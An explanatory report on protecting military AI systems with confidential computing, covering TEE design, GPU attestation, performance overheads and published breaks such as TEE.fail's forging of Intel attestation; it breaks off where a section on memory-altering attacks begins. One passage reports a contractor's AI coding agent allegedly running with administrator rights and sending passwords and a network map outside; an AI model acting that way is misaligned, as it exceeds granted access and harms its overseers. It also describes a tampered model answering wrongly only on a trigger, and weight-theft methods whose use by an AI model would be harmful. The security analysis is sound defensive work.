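# Encrypted and trusted computing as protection for military AI systems

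## What is there to protect, and from whom?

Encrypted and trusted computing is a family of techniques for keeping data and programs safe on a computer that their owner does not fully control. The central technique, confidential computing, runs programs inside trusted execution environments. These are processor features that isolate a program and encrypt its memory so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter it. Homomorphic encryption goes further and allows computation on data without decrypting it. Armed forces combine such methods with older ones, chiefly guarded buildings and air gaps. An air-gapped system has no connection to outside networks.

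Armed forces now run large AI models, and private companies supply nearly everything involved, including the chips, the software, the models themselves and often the buildings. A protection that stops a foreign hacker may not stop a bribed technician, and encryption cannot stop an officer with a valid login from using the system unlawfully.

### Where military AI runs

The best-documented deployments are American. On 1 May 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements to bring commercial AI onto its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The official release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists eight companies: SpaceX (which now includes the AI developer xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Their systems go onto networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which are grades the department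 uses to rate cloud systems by the sensitivity of the information they hold. Level 6 covers information up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified* (2026). Secret is the middle of the three main US classification levels, between confidential and top secret, according to the broadcaster DW. Public accounts of Level 7 are vaguer, and the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* does not define it.

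The department already uses these models for classified work. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, put the migration at about 90% complete in September. The department had fallen out with Anthropic over permitted uses. People working on Maven, a Palantir platform, now have OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. Having several vendors protects the department against losing any one of them, but it also adds companies whose code and staff the department has to trust.

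Some of this computing runs in government regions of commercial clouds, which are data centres that a cloud company reserves for public-sector work. The market is growing. *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026) reports a new Amazon service for contractors and up to $1 billion in cloud credits for US intelligence agencies.

Other models will run in data centres accredited as Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), the sealed rooms where agencies store and analyse classified intelligence. In July 2026 CoreWeave (2026), a company that rents out AI chips, announced plans with the defence contractor Leidos to offer its cloud inside such facilities. CoreWeave would provide the computing platform, and Leidos would provide the security architecture, accreditation support and cyber operations. In *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified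 AI cloud for US spies*, Constantin (2026) sees clearance as a bigger constraint on the venture than chips. The venture is still a plan, and its scale depends on what Congress funds.

In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing whether to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data, which models had until then only read while answering questions. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, explains that a copy of the model would be trained on the data in an accredited data centre. The department would keep ownership of the data, company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearance, and the training would first be tried on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*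 quotes MIT Technology Review as seeing "unique security risks" in the idea. Surveillance reports would become part of the model, so a thief who copied it might recover some of them, and a user cleared to use the model might extract a report he was not cleared to read.

Equipment in the field also needs protection. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Pentagon classified AI push expected to drive demand for rugged embedded computing* describes AI processors for aircraft, ships, satellites, vehicles and forward positions, where space, power and cooling are limited. The Marine Corps is testing AI agents for battalions that have lost contact with their command, according to AiF's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, a Russian newspaper's summary of a US audit report. These battalions don't have the guards that a data centre has, and an enemy can capture their computers.

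The rules for all this are unsettled. On 27 October 2026 Michael ordered a study of commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks. Its questions include what the buildings must look like and how vendors should get access to customer data, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

### One leased server

Suppose an army leases a server from a cloud company and uses it to run a language model with 70 billion parameters that analyses secret intelligence reports. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. At one byte (8 bits) per weight, they take up 70 GB.

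How an attacker could steal the weights depends on their size. Copying 70 GB takes a little over nine minutes over a one-gigabit connection, but almost 18 years through a hidden channel that carries a thousand bits a second. The same channel can carry a 10-kilobyte intelligence report in 80 seconds and a 256-bit encryption key in about a quarter of a second. A channel too slow to steal the weights can therefore still do serious harm by exposing other secrets. The research organisation RAND (2024) considers the size of the most advanced models, which run to terabytes, an advantage for the defender because large copies are easier to notice and block. That advantage is smaller here because 70 GB fits on a memory stick.

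An AI system's answers need protection too, sometimes more than the documents behind them. Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom gives an example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. An AI system has access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployments, each properly controlled. If someone asks it which units are likely to struggle over the next 60 days, the answer is an assessment of weaknesses that no single document contained.

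### Hijacking and misuse

Hijacking means gaining control over what a computing system runs or outputs without its owner's authority, as when a foreign service secretly swaps the model on the leased server. Misuse means use by someone with legitimate access for a purpose that law, orders or agreed rules forbid, as when an analyst looks up a former spouse in the intelligence reports. Encryption doesn't stop the analyst, because the system decrypts the reports for her in normal use.

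The US Air Force seems to have suffered a hijacking in 2026. Reuters reported on 27 November that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the service's main cloud platform. One source said they had used a software flaw to reach the control plane, the layer from which administrators manage the rest of the platform. The report, carried by Global News as *U.S. Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform targeted in hack*, relies on anonymous sources. The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor specifically denied the breach, and a source told the Associated Press that the breach had not reached any classified systems, according to Inquisitr's *Hackers breach Air Force's Cloud One, sources tell Reuters* (2026).

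Security engineers divide the possible damage into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and Cloud One offers a military example of each:

- Confidentiality means that only authorised people learn the data. From the control plane, intruders could in theory have checked the operational status of military aircraft. Nobody has established that they did.
- Integrity means that nobody alters data or programs without authority. Cloud One also hosts a system that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations. An intruder who changed its counts could send aircraft to a base with nothing to load (again, there is no evidence that anyone tried).
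- Availability means that the system works when its users need it. This loss did happen. After the discovery, Air Force staff could not install updates for applications on the platform, at a moment when a new batch of serious software flaws had just come to light.

A loss of integrity in an AI model can be very hard to detect. A tampered model could behave normally for months and give wrong answers only when a report mentions a particular unit.

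Misuse grows with the number of people who have a login. The War Department counted more than 1.3 million users in the first five months of GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, includes misuse of AI tools on classified networks among its concerns. Misuse can also overlap with hijacking. In October 2026 the magazine WIRED reported that a contractor at Accenture had connected a personal AI coding agent to a Pentagon system on NIPRNet, the department's unclassified network. The agent reportedly ran for about two months with administrator rights and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. According to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations to be without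 merit. If the account is right, the contractor gave outsiders what they would need for a hijacking, possibly without meaning any harm.

### What a guarantee rests on

The trusted computing base is all the hardware, software and people that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. A component belongs to the base whether or not anyone has good reason to trust it. If the guarantee is that nobody outside the army reads the reports on the leased server, the base on ordinary equipment includes the processor, the AI accelerator, their firmware, the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine into several virtual ones) and every cloud administrator with sufficient rights. Confidential computing tries to remove the hypervisor and the administrators from that list, but the list can still be long. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*,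 point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on a trusted execution environment in the server's main processor to isolate their memory, so the processor stays in the base.

A root of trust is the component, usually a key or code fixed in a chip, that all the other security checks depend on. When the leased server starts, permanent code in the chip checks the digital signature on the firmware. The firmware then checks the operating system, and the operating system checks the program that loads the model. Nothing checks the chip itself. An attacker who steals the manufacturer's secret signing key can write malicious firmware that passes the first check, and every later check then runs on a machine the attacker controls.

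A side channel is information that leaks through timing, power use, radio emission or access patterns instead of through the intended output. For example, a program might compare a password letter by letter and stop at the first mistake. An eight-letter password has about 209 billion possibilities, but an attacker who can measure how long each refusal takes learns how many letters were right. The attacker then needs at most 26 guesses for each position, or 208 in all, and doesn't have to break any encryption. Language models leak in a similar way when the time they take depends on what they are processing, which is why RAND's strictest set of measures includes a constant response time.

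### Five kinds of attacker

An attack on the leased server can start from five positions:

- A remote hacker reaches it only over a network and needs a software flaw or a stolen password.
- The operator of the host machine, here the cloud company, controls the hypervisor and can normally read the memory of anything that runs above it. An outsider who takes over an administrator's account gains the same position.
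- A person with physical access, such as a technician, a burglar or a soldier who captures a field unit, can attach probes or carry off the drives.
- A supplier can plant a weakness in a chip, in firmware, in a software update or in the model before the army ever switches the server on.
- An authorised user has a valid login and needs to break nothing.

A state-level attacker is an intelligence or military service that can combine hacking, human agents, physical access and pressure on suppliers over years. For instance, it could recruit a technician to install a device that its hackers then reach from abroad.

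### How much an attacker can bring to bear

An attacker's resources matter as much as its position. After interviewing 32 specialists, RAND sorted attacks into five tiers of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defined a matching security level (SL1 to SL5) for each. The table gives the upper end of each tier for a single operation.

| Tier | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers | Matching level |
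|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider | $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people with mixed skills, a year | $10 million | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
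| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their few highest priorities | SL5 |

The leading states can run an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, so an army should expect such operations routinely. The budgets also understate what states can do, because an intelligence service can reuse a flaw it has already found in widely used software at little extra cost, and the top tier draws on state infrastructure and access built up over decades. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) kept the same figures when it extended the scheme from weights to research know-how. Still, AI that finds software flaws quickly probably lets a small team do more in 2026 than the table suggests.

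RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* also roughly estimates how often a single operation would succeed with each of 38 methods. For digital access to an air-gapped network, the estimate is 20 to 40% at OC4 and 60 to 80% at OC5. For side channels, it is 20 to 40% at OC4 and 40 to 60% at OC5. For bribery, it is already 60 to 80% at OC3 and exceeds 80% at OC5. The estimates assume that the victim is an average technology company with basic security, so the bribery figure is a poor guide to the risk from soldiers with security clearances. But where a method targets a specific defence, RAND assumed that the defence was in place, which makes the air-gap figure more relevant to a classified network. Success means only a step towards the weights, and an operation may need several.

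RAND's wording is weaker for SL5 than for the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" all or most attacks from its tier, whereas one "could plausibly" claim this for SL5, which RAND considered out of reach in 2024. (Thiergart and colleagues have since drafted a standard for it.) The levels also cover less than an army needs. RAND looked only at the theft or copying of weights, not at tampering, outages or the misuse of legitimate access, so a high rating for the leased server would not show that its answers are sound or that its users obey the law. The specialists disagreed sharply about the upper levels even on theft. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, and others thought no system would ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

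## How does a trusted execution environment protect an AI model?

A program has to decrypt its data before it can compute with them, so encrypting the leased server's disks and network connection doesn't keep the cloud company out. A trusted execution environment protects the decrypted copy. For AI work, it is usually a confidential virtual machine, a whole virtual computer, including its operating system, that runs inside the protected area.

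### How the processor shields memory

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes what Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP) have in common. The processor creates a temporary encryption key for each confidential virtual machine. Data are unencrypted inside the processor chip because the circuits cannot compute on them otherwise. An encryption engine in the memory controller encrypts the data with that machine's key when they leave for the memory chips and decrypts them when they return. A hypervisor that copies the memory or a technician who removes a memory module gets only ciphertext.

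Encryption alone is not enough, because the hypervisor still allocates memory and could save an encrypted page and restore it later without being able to read it. Suppose the army deletes an analyst's account at noon. If the hypervisor then restores an eleven o'clock copy of the page holding the account list, the account works again. Under TDX, a small program signed by Intel, the TDX module, manages the private memory, and the hypervisor cannot alter it. Under SEV-SNP, the processor keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page and blocks writes by anything but the owner. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) recommends SEV-SNP because AMD's older SEV lacks this table.

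The hypervisor still decides when the confidential virtual machine gets processor time and how much, carries its network traffic, and can shut everything down. The cloud company could therefore severely slow the army's model or stop it during an operation. It could also see when the model is busy, and that timing alone may be informative, for example if activity surges at three in the morning.

An administrator may also be able to get in through standard management software. Many clouds use Kubernetes, a program that starts and manages software across many machines. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that a Kubernetes administrator can use a standard command to open a session with full rights inside a confidential virtual machine. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the session runs inside the protected machine. Their own system releases keys only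 to a particular application whose code it has checked, and it disables the functions that would let an administrator copy that application's memory. The army could also insist on running Kubernetes itself.

Protection also depends on how much software is inside the protected area. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) compares TDX with SGX, an older Intel technique that encloses a single program. TDX runs existing AI software on a standard Linux system and is much easier to use, but the whole operating system becomes part of the trusted computing base, so a flaw anywhere in it could expose the weights.

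### How NVIDIA brings the GPU inside

Language models do most of their arithmetic on GPUs (graphics processing units), the most common AI accelerators. A processor with TDX or SEV-SNP treats a GPU like any other plugged-in device and blocks it from the confidential virtual machine's memory. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, introduced with the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200 chips), lets the virtual machine use the GPU without exposing that memory to others.

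NVIDIA first gives each GPU an identity by burning a unique secret key into it during manufacture and certifying the matching public key. The GPU's permanent start-up code then accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

The NVIDIA driver inside the confidential virtual machine and the GPU then secure the link between them. They agree on a shared secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method for deriving a common key over a line that others can listen to. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for the H100 that the two sides derive from this secret for different kinds of traffic. The driver encrypts the weights and places them in a "bounce buffer", ordinary memory that the hypervisor can also reach. The GPU fetches and decrypts them. Each message carries an authentication tag, and both sides keep a counter, so the receiver rejects altered or repeated messages.

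The GPU also has to block the host's administrators, who can normally read its memory and control registers directly. In confidential mode, a firewall blocks most of this access. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the entire 16-megabyte control window of an H100, which took about 4.2 million reads. The GPU returned zero for 99.78% of them, but 1,042 fields still gave values, and NVIDIA has not published an explanation of what these registers do. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU also disables its debugging port and performance counters, and gives the server's remote-management chip only basic health information.

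The encrypted link to the GPU still leaks some information. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but leaves the headers readable. An attacker who controls the host can follow these commands and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. The time a large transfer takes also reveals something about its size. Gu and colleagues could not check the part that moves users' data and launches computations, because that software is closed-source. These leaks don't expose the weights, but the link protects the data better than it hides what the machine is doing.

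### Is the GPU's own memory encrypted?

Published accounts differ on whether a model's weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that the weights do stay encrypted there on NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation B200 chip. However, they measured speed and took the security properties as given.

Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, do not encrypt the contents of their memory. Gu and colleagues explain that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory for the GPU to process them. Edgeless Systems, a confidential computing company, likewise says that everything inside the H100 runs in plaintext. The hardware protects this data through access control, reserving most of the memory as a protected region and blocking the host from reading it.

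The B200 very probably works the same way. NVIDIA (2025) states in its release notes for confidential computing that one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, encrypts its traffic with external memory chips. The notes contain no such statement for the H100 or the B200. The products differ because the RTX PRO 6000's memory chips sit separately on the circuit board, where someone could tap the wires, while the H100 and B200 have their memory in the same sealed package as the processor. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys for encrypting "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but they don't describe any encryption of stored GPU data, and the phrase may refer to transfers.

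NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, protects GPU memory, but it does not explain how.

The distinction matters mainly to an attacker who can open the package. Gu and colleagues consider opening it difficult and likely to destroy the chip. The attacker would also have to open the package while the GPU was running, because this type of memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off.

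### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin compared

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the main processor | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted, through bounce buffers; faster direct encryption planned | Inside the protected domain, according to NVIDIA |
| Links between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted, for up to 8 GPUs | Inside the protected domain, for 72 GPUs |
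| GPU memory | Plaintext behind access control | Very probably the same | Protected by an unspecified method |

The leased server can avoid the weakest entry in this table, the protection of traffic between GPUs, by running the model on a single GPU. The model's 70 GB of weights fit in an H100's 80 GB of memory but leave little room for the reports it is processing. They fit easily in a B200's 183 GB.

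Larger models need several GPUs, which constantly exchange intermediate results. On Hopper, these results cross the links between GPUs unencrypted, a choice NVIDIA made for speed. Blackwell has dedicated hardware to encrypt the links, but software support came later. In August 2025, NVIDIA still allowed only one B200 per confidential virtual machine. In a later post on NVIDIA's developer forum, under the heading *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user confirmed that eight B200s were working together with full link encryption.

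A model too big for one server is even harder to run in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid note that this mode blocks the usual direct path between a GPU and the network card, so data for another server must take a slow route through the main processor. Vera Rubin partly solves this by putting 72 GPUs and 36 processors in one rack, within a single protected domain. NVIDIA announced that partners would sell the racks from the second half of 2026, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). NVIDIA makes both the GPUs and the processors in these racks, so a buyer who now relies on NVIDIA plus Intel or AMD would rely on NVIDIA for both.

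### From power-on to the first answer

These protections help the army only if the remote machine has them. A dishonest operator could start an ordinary virtual machine and call it confidential. Remote attestation lets the army check the machine before handing over anything valuable.

Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, set out the procedure in a draft report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), numbered IR 8320E. NIST writes for civilian systems, and its guidance does not govern classified ones, but the same steps would apply. The authors demonstrate them with an encrypted model and sample health data on a TDX virtual machine in Microsoft's cloud. With the GPU checks that Gu and colleagues traced, the sequence for the leased server looks like this:

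1. **Preparation.** The army encrypts the weights on its own premises and gives the cloud company only the encrypted file. It keeps the key, along with a list of approved measurements. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of software that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit.

2. **Measured boot.** The cloud company starts the confidential virtual machine. The TDX module measures its initial contents, and each piece of software measures the next before starting it. This only makes a record, and a malicious program would still start. Meanwhile the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware. It then derives an attestation key from its burned-in secret and the firmware's measurements, so different firmware would produce a different key.

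3. **The processor's report.** The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and requests a report that contains its measurements and the public key. As Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe, the processor authenticates this report and passes it to a separate protected program on the same server, which signs it with a key that Intel has certified. The signature is evidence that a genuine TDX processor started exactly this software. It is no evidence that the software is free of flaws. It also means nothing if someone has extracted a signing key, as the researchers behind the TEE.fail attack did in 2025.

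4. **The GPU's report.** A checking program in the virtual machine sends the GPU a random number. The GPU returns it with up to 64 measurements and signs the whole. The random number shows that the report is new and not a recording. The signature, which leads back to NVIDIA through a chain of five certificates, shows that the chip is a genuine NVIDIA GPU with this firmware. It doesn't show where the chip is or who is standing next to it with a probe.

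5. **The verifier's check.** A service called the verifier examines the signatures and looks up whether the makers have revoked any certificates. It then compares the measurements with reference values. NVIDIA supplies and signs the values for its firmware, which proves where they came from but not that the firmware is sound. The army has to produce the values for its own software. If everything matches, the verifier signs a token. The token proves only that the verifier was satisfied, so anyone who controls the verifier can approve any machine.

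6. **Key release.** The virtual machine sends the token to the army's key broker, a program that compares it with the army's policy. A separate key-management system applies its own policy before it gives up the key. The broker then encrypts the key so that only the holder of the virtual machine's private key can open it.

7. **Inference.** The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over the protected link. Asad and Grunseid measured between 3.5 and 10 GB per second on this path in different tests, so loading 70 GB would take between 7 and 20 seconds, compared with under 2 seconds without protection. The army's analysts can then connect, through an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine.

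The same service would normally check both the processor and the GPU, although the GPU check can also run entirely inside the virtual machine. In that case, the army has to include the checking program in the measurements it approves. Otherwise, the cloud company could replace the program with one that accepts every GPU.

Attestation doesn't show which model produced a given answer, even when every signature is valid. Chantasantitam and colleagues address this with a system that adds measurements of the model, its inputs and its outputs to the signed report. On a TDX machine with an H100, the system slowed common operations by less than 11%. A commander could use such a report to confirm that a particular assessment came from the approved model. The army can guard against a swapped file more simply, with encryption that detects changes to the ciphertext. But if the developer planted a flaw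 in the weights before the army encrypted them, both methods would protect the flawed model.

Attestation also relies on measurements taken when the machine starts. If a hacker exploits a bug in the model's software an hour later, those measurements stay the same, and the machine would pass the same check again. NVIDIA recommends attesting regularly, which catches a machine that someone has restarted with different software but can miss this kind of break-in.

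### Who attests when there is no internet?

In the NIST draft, the verifier is an online service that Intel runs. The standard software for checking the GPU also fetches reference values and the status of each certificate from NVIDIA over the internet. Computers on an air-gapped network can't reach either company's servers.

The site therefore has to run the verifier itself. Edgeless Systems confirms that a customer can check an H100's report offline, without NVIDIA's service. Schambach and colleagues built an attestation service that covers the whole system and that the customer can host. The service runs in its own trusted execution environment, and users attest it before giving it their policies and keys. It then checks the processor, the GPU and the application, and releases secrets only if all three pass.

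The army would need staff outside the site to collect certificates, reference values and revocation lists from the makers and carry them in. These go out of date between imports. If staff import new lists once a month and Intel revokes a stolen key the day after an import, the site will accept that key for another four weeks. Delays also cause servers with new firmware to fail the check until their new reference values arrive.

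Attestation does not protect the army from a contractor that runs both the servers and the verifier in a classified data centre, because the contractor's administrators could tamper with a server and then approve it. The army should run the verifier and the key system with its own people, or at least have a different company run them. Intel and NVIDIA stay in the trusted computing base either way, since the signatures lead back to keys they control.

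Field units are harder to protect. A vehicle that has lost contact with headquarters can't get the weight key from a distant key broker after a restart. Either it carries the key and the verifier on board, where an enemy who captures the vehicle gets them too, or it loses access to its model whenever the power fails.

### What the protection costs

Measured slowdowns range from almost nothing to more than half. The table shows the loss of throughput (text processed per second), except in the last row, which shows the added time per training step. A token is a word or part of a word.

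| Hardware | Model | Workload | Overhead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Intel Xeon processor, TDX, no GPU | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 1,024 tokens in, 128 out | 6–11% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One H100 | Llama 2, 7 billion | Various batch and input sizes | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One H200, TDX | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 128 tokens in, 128 out | 35–63% | Schambach and colleagues |
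| One B200, TDX, standard software | Qwen3, 8 billion | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, TDX, adapted software | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 1,024 tokens in, 256 out, up to 32 requests at once | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, TDX, adapted software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out, 32 requests at once | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
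| Eight B200s, TDX | In-house models, 41 and 43 billion | Training | 11–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, convincingly explain most of the spread. The GPU does arithmetic at nearly full speed, and the slowdown comes from moving data and commands across a protected boundary. To produce each token, the main processor sends the GPU many small commands, and encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each one. In one test, a step took about 185 commands, which added more than 2 milliseconds of delay. When Asad and Grunseid bundled a test program's commands into a single package, its slowdown fell from 141% to 4%.

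The other large loss comes from the GPU sitting idle. Ordinary AI software starts on the next token while it is still copying the last one back from the GPU, but confidential mode makes it wait for each copy to finish. A change to the software restores the overlap and removes nearly all of this loss on a single GPU. Schambach and colleagues used different software and a small model with short texts, so fixed delays took up the largest share of the running time. Their overhead shrank as they processed more requests together, which fits this explanation, although nobody has rerun their test with the changes.

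Their result is still a useful warning, because at a loss of 35% the army needs about three servers to do the work of two. The 72-billion-parameter test most closely resembles the leased server. In that test, Asad and Grunseid found a median loss of 1.2% across ten combinations of input and output length, with a worst case of 6.5%. With several GPUs, the encrypted links between them add overhead that software can't remove. On the eight-GPU system, the loss rose to about 14% when answers were short.

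An army without confidential GPUs could run the model on the main processors alone. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 doesn't fit into the memory of one processor in the servers that Chrapek and colleagues tested. When they spread the work over two, TDX added 12 to 24% overhead, and the model took more than 200 milliseconds per token, which is slower than most people read. That might be fast enough for overnight analysis but probably not for a busy headquarters.

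### What the makers exclude

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's design covers software attacks, attacks on the encryption, attempts to restore old data or old firmware, and "basic physical attacks". It does not cover "sophisticated physical attacks" or attempts to stop the system from working (denial of service).

Sources differ on which physical attacks count as basic and which as sophisticated. NVIDIA aims to defeat a listening device on the link to the GPU or on the main memory, though for the memory it relies on the processor's maker. It treats opening a chip package to probe the inside as sophisticated. Chantasantitam and colleagues, whose assumptions broadly follow Intel's, exclude devices on the memory wiring and the physical swapping of GPUs, and leave side channels to other defences. An army that buys "confidential computing" should therefore ask each maker whether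 its product protects against probes on the memory, because the label doesn't show whether it does.

In a guarded data centre, other measures can partly make up for this exclusion, since an attacker has to get a person and equipment to the server unnoticed. Those measures don't protect a captured field unit, which the enemy can take to a laboratory and work on for months. The enemy needs to succeed only once if the unit carries its own weight key.

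A trusted execution environment also cannot prevent denial of service, because the operator can still cut the virtual machine's power or network connection. A cloud company could do this under pressure from a government, and so could an intruder who has taken over its control plane. The weights would stay secret, but the army would lose the use of its model. To guard against this, the army needs a second copy at a site the operator cannot switch off.

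The makers' lists also do not include misuse by people with a valid login. Confidential computing hides this misuse from the cloud company's staff, who can no longer see what an analyst asks.

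## How have trusted execution environments been broken?

Since late 2024, researchers have broken Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the three trusted execution environments that servers commonly use. Some attacks used a device attached to the server's memory, while others needed only control of the host's software, which a cloud company's administrators already have.

### Why fast memory encryption leaks

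A server's processor exchanges many gigabytes with its memory every second and has to encrypt all of it without slowing down. Intel and AMD therefore use XTS and XEX, which are fast, simple modes of the standard cipher AES. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the ciphertext depends only on the key, the data and the physical address where the data are stored. The encryption is thus deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always give the same ciphertext until the key changes.

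Suppose the leased server keeps a brigade's status at one fixed address and rewrites it every hour. Someone watching the wires between processor and memory would see ciphertexts like these (real ones are longer):

| Hour | Status | Deterministic encryption | Encryption that changes with every write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ready | 8F2C | 8F2C |
| 2 | Ready | 8F2C | 51D0 |
| 3 | Not ready | C47A | E93B |
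| 4 | Ready | 8F2C | 07A6 |

With deterministic encryption, the watcher can see that something changed at hour 3 and changed back at hour 4. If a newspaper later reports that the brigade was not ready at hour 3, the watcher knows what both ciphertexts mean and can read the status every hour from then on without learning the key. The watcher can't learn anything from the last column.

The watcher has to see a value again to recognise it, so this works best on data with few possible values. The dictionary also covers only one address. A long random key is therefore fairly safe while it sits in memory, but it becomes vulnerable when a program uses it piece by piece. Model weights rarely repeat, but an attack called HyperTheft still recovered them from ciphertexts in 2024, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk.

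### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik LLC disclosed an attack on current servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how they used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket and lets an attacker observe the traffic. The researchers built their interposer for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. It was the first to work on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. They attacked fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel's security announcement, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), adds fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors to the list.

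The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of the host's operating system. Schneier (2025) calls it a three-minute attack in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. A technician and an administrator at the cloud company could carry it out together, or one employee who does both jobs could do it alone.

The most valuable secret the researchers recovered was Intel's Provisioning Certification Key. Every server with SGX or TDX has one, which Intel certifies, and a protected program uses it to certify the keys that sign attestation reports. The program signs with ECDSA, a common method that needs a new secret number, *k*, for every signature. It processes *k* a few bits at a time, fetching an entry from a small table for each piece. If the pieces were two bits long, the table would have four entries. A watcher who recognised their ciphertexts could read a 256-bit *k* in 128 steps,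 although *k* has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

Anyone who knows *k* can calculate the permanent key *d*. A signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*, and for a message with the hash *h* they satisfy *s* = (*h* + *r·d*)/*k* in modular arithmetic, which leaves *d* as the only unknown. The researchers needed to observe only one signature being made. They took the key from a machine that Intel's attestation system rated as fully up to date, and could then sign a report describing any software on any machine claimed to be a TDX machine.

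They used this to defeat NVIDIA's confidential computing without breaking the GPU or stealing a key from it. A GPU's report doesn't show which server the GPU is in, so the verifier relies on the confidential virtual machine for that information. The researchers combined a forged TDX report with a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer. Two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection. If someone did this to the army, its key broker would verify every signature and release the key to the weights, and the operator could then read the weights from ordinary memory.

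The damage on AMD was more limited. Ciphertext Hiding, a feature of AMD's Zen 5 servers, stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's ciphertext, but it doesn't stop an attacker from reading it off the wires to memory. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine. OpenSSL's code was "constant-time", meaning that its running time doesn't depend on the secret, but this doesn't protect against an attacker who recognises ciphertexts. The stolen keys belonged to the application, but Sakurai explains that Intel's attestation keys, which vouch for whole machines, pass through main memory, where an interposer can reach them. The theft of such keys is therefore mainly an Intel problem.

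The researchers also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain whose servers all share one master key. They extracted a private key from one server and used it to obtain the master key. An army that used one key to protect its model at ten sites would run the same risk, because a break-in at the worst-guarded site would expose the weights at all ten.

### Reading memory and altering it

TEE.fail only reads data, but other attacks change the data the processor gets from memory, which could let an attacker tamper with a model's answers as well as steal data.

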